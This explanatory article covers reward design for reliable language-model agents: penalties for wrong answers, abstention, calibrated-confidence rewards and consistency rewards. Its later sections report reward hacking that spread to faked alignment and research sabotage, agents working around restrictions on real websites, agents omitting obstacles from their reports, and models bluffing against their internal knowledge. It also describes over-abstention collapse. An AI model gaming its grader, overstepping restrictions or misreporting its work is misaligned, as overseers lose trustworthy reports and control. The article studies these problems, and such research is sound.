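With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of two for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives three.) *TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of one puts the threshold at 50%.

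Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, because the right level of caution depends on it. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they call these "open-rubric" evaluations. They suggest converting existing benchmarks to this format, because special tests for made-up answers rarely reach the leaderboards.

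Stating the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to change a model that has already learned to guess. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time averages about −9 points per question, while abstaining scores 0.

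### Paying for "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the reward. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition-style maths, each with a different penalty. The table shows results on 2,538 unseen problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
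| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty to 1 eliminated nearly half of the model's errors and lowered its share of right answers by one point. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the two are closer to equal.

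Some of the lost answers can be recovered, because an honest "I don't know" shows which questions need more effort. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, asking again whenever the model abstained raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

On the same puzzles, the penalty sometimes made the model abstain too much. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, then recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

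*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this collapse happens. Its reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. This sets the same threshold as a penalty of c/(1 − c), so a c of 0.75 matches a penalty of three. Early in training, a model may succeed at so few tasks that the fallback earns more reward almost everywhere. The model then stops attempting tasks before it has learned to do them, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from. In a maze with an easy safe square, ordinary policy-gradient training collapsed in this way at every tested c of 0.3 or more. At a c of 0.1, the model instead stopped using the fallback.

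Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

A logarithm is steepest near zero, so a success counts for more when successes are rare, as in Song and colleagues' single loss. This helps a model stop taking the fallback nearly every time, but only if it sometimes samples a success. If every attempt in a group takes the fallback, there is still no difference in reward to learn from.

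The new objective also allows more gambling than the reward it replaces. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p whenever it tries a task and can't tell the good attempts from the bad in advance. If p is below c, the average reward is highest when the model never tries, but the logarithmic objective is highest when the model tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c at 0.75 and p at 0.5, the model would try half the time and make an error in a quarter of all runs.

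The measured results are still impressive. On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate was 79.1% when it was told to always answer and 8.9% when it was told to be careful. The share of problems it solved also fell by 3.1 percentage points, a notable loss for a model that had been solving at most 21%, but a user would have far fewer wrong answers to check.

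Arora and colleagues also tested an agent on Minesweeper, where it had to make irreversible choices over many turns. Revealing a mine counted as an error, clearing the board as a success, and running out of turns without hitting a mine as the fallback.

| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| New objective, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| New objective, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
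| New objective, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The model trained only on success made most of its errors late in the game, when it was running out of turns and could earn a reward only by making a risky move. Rewarding the fallback reduced these risky moves, and at the two higher settings it also raised success, perhaps because careful play leads to easier boards. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks. Minesweeper also has an obvious safe outcome, but a developer training a software agent would have to decide whether a half-finished change with a clear explanation counts as a safe outcome.

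*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes its similar results as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a model can be unable to learn the right behaviour even when the scoring rule favours it. Its fix is to keep the model answering and reward it for reporting how sure it is.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the best-known reward of this kind, RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

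R = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%.

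If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the model can earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an honestly reported 50% chance of being correct earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model separately on maths and on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

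| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Success only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the subjects used in training. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model rewarded only for success to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence barely helped, reducing the error in its confidence on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the part of predictability that Rabanser and colleagues found had stopped improving on GAIA. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one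 rose from 50% to 69%.

A developer could also train a second model to judge the first one's answers, leaving the first unchanged. On maths, this approach matched RLCR on calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better on unfamiliar subjects, but its average calibration error there was 0.21, which is still too large for anyone to take its confidence at face value.

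*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier rewards for calibration cover single answers, not an agent's eventual success on a long task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends RLCR to agents with tools and finds that confidence can become uninformative when right and wrong attempts earn similar rewards. Under RLCR's formula, an agent that always reports zero confidence earns exactly 0 whether it is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by succeeding. The paper's remedy keeps the rewards for right and wrong attempts apart, and its gains carried over to noisy search results.

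Honest confidence can help a user decide which results to check, but it doesn't make an agent succeed any more often.

### Rewarding the same behaviour on every run

The most direct way to reward repeated success is to train on pass^k itself. If a task has a success rate of p, raising p slightly raises pass^k by kpᵏ⁻¹ times as much. For k = 8, this factor is 3.8 when the model already succeeds 90% of the time and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. The objective would therefore concentrate training on tasks the model almost always gets right, whereas using the logarithm of p would favour tasks it almost always fails. Training on pass^k makes sense as a last stage, once the model has the abilities it needs, but it would require many attempts per task because failures would be rare by then.

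Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, reward similar behaviour instead of repeated success. They run an agent twice from the same state s and compare its actions turn by turn. A language model scores each pair as 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence is the expected total,

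U(s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

where dₜ is the disagreement at turn t and γ is a number below 1 that gives later turns less weight. A small network learns to predict U from the conversation so far, and GRPO trains the agent to keep the prediction low. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the agent completes the task.

The main test covered two small Qwen2.5 models on two tool-use benchmarks, with eight runs of each of eight tasks. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the agent's progress across runs divided by its average progress.

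| Benchmark and model | Spread before | Spread after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, 3B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| ToolSandbox, 7B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| τ²-Bench, 3B | 1.32 | 0.91 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| τ²-Bench, 7B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 11.2% | 12.5% |

The spread fell in seven of eight settings, counting the tests of newer models. The evidence that agents became more reliable is much weaker. Each setting had 64 runs, so the drop in success on the second row amounts to three runs. The paper also reports pass^3, but several of these figures are higher than the success rate on a single attempt. This can't happen when both are measured on the same runs of the same tasks, so the two columns can't be compared.

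On τ²-Bench, training the larger model didn't reduce the disagreement it targeted, which went from 0.873 to 0.875. Imitating expert demonstrations reduced disagreement to 0.800 and raised success to 25.0%.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. On one τ²-Bench task, the larger model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while its runs became more alike. An agent that always gave the same useless reply would have a perfect divergence of zero. Abichandani and colleagues think they avoided that outcome because their agents were already fairly competent and training changed them only a little. In their one test of the obvious safeguard, adding a reward for progress made the agent less consistent and slightly lowered its average progress. They suspect the progress reward was too sparse, since agents made much of their progress in the last few turns.

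### Training under varied conditions

A consistency reward penalizes differences between runs, but these differences often have a cause outside the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three computer-use agents. The share of tasks solved three times in a row rose by about 5 percentage points for two of them and fell by about 6 for the third.

Clearer instructions helped more dependably. When the researchers rewrote tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share rose from 45% to 58% for an agent using GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a request is ambiguous, an agent should find out what the user means, but a consistency reward might teach it to choose the same wrong interpretation every time.

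Small changes in the situation matter too. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61% to 56%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that even on very simple questions, the best five models are right 96% to 98% of the time but get all four questions in a related set right only 86% of the time on average.

Developers can train for this without a new reward by varying the conditions and rewarding success as usual. If e stands for the wording, the tools and any faults in a particular run, the objective is

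E over e [ E[R(τ) | e] ]

An agent that relies on one tool always working then loses reward whenever the tool fails. For example, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limits, which helped agents when turns were scarce. The varied harnesses in NVIDIA's agent records probably made Nemotron more robust in the same way, though Nemotron learned from those records by imitation. Neither experiment made tools fail or reworded the instructions during training, so the case for training on faults rests on analogy.

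Average reward also gives rare conditions little weight. If a tool fails in 1% of training runs, an agent that always mishandles the failure loses at most 1% of its reward. To give the agent a stronger incentive to handle faults, developers would have to make them much more common in training than in use.

### Learning the score instead of the task

All these rewards depend on a grader, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic studied its wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with rewards in coding environments where such cheating was possible. Anthropic had previously used these environments to train its models.

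The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never scored, including pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Preventing the cheating prevented the wider damage, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though the model still learned to cheat. The damage therefore depended on how training presented the cheating as well as on the reward. Because the researchers had given the model the information about cheating, the experiment shows that such damage can happen but doesn't show how often it happens in normal training.

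Developers have reported milder behaviour from their recent models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

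OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

The cause of this behaviour has to be inferred. Outcome rewards are a plausible cause, since an agent that stops at a restriction gets no reward, and one that admits to a missing file may get less than one whose report looks complete. But a finished model has been through every stage of training, and it might also have learned persistence from the records of other agents, or misjudged what the restriction covered. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could report obstacles but often didn't by default. To identify the cause,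 a developer would have to train two copies of a model with different rewards and compare them.

### Can better grading fix this?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran this kind of comparison on small models. In one task, a model reads a program and gives a verdict. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the reward pays that answer b points without checking. A confirmed bug earns r points. If the model finds a valid failing input in a share p of its attempts, reporting the bug pays better than bluffing when

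pr > b

One of their coding models had a p of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer. Across seven experimental conditions covering code, logic problems and school maths, no model above this threshold ended up bluffing most of the time, while models well below it collapsed into bluffing. In one logic task, a simple classifier could still read the truth from the collapsed model's internal state, so the model had kept the relevant information but learned to give answers that contradicted it.

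This is the best argument that better grading can work. The threshold comes from simple arithmetic, and changing the rewards changed how honest the models were. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that developers may not have to keep the reward for honesty high permanently. On one logic task, models first trained with a high reward for honesty stayed at least 67% honest after it was lowered. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended no more than 47% honest. The experiments with penalties and fallbacks also support this argument, as does Anthropic's finding that preventing the cheating prevented the damage.

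But the same experiments show that a developer can easily set the reward for honest reports too high. When it was three times the break-even amount, both coding models began calling about half of the correct programs buggy. The right reward depends on p, which varies between tasks and rises during training. Kalai and colleagues concede a similar problem with penalties, because the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which depends on the user and the application.

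The more serious objection is that a reward can only correct what the grader detects. Better tests let fewer bad programs pass, but they don't catch all of them, and a model that trains for long enough may find the ones that still pass. This affects every reward for reliability, since grading confidence, consistency or safe fallbacks requires someone to establish what happened, which is much easier for a maths answer than for a week of office work. A tester who knows that a file is missing can penalise an agent for leaving this out of its report, but a user who doesn't know has no reason to mark the report down.
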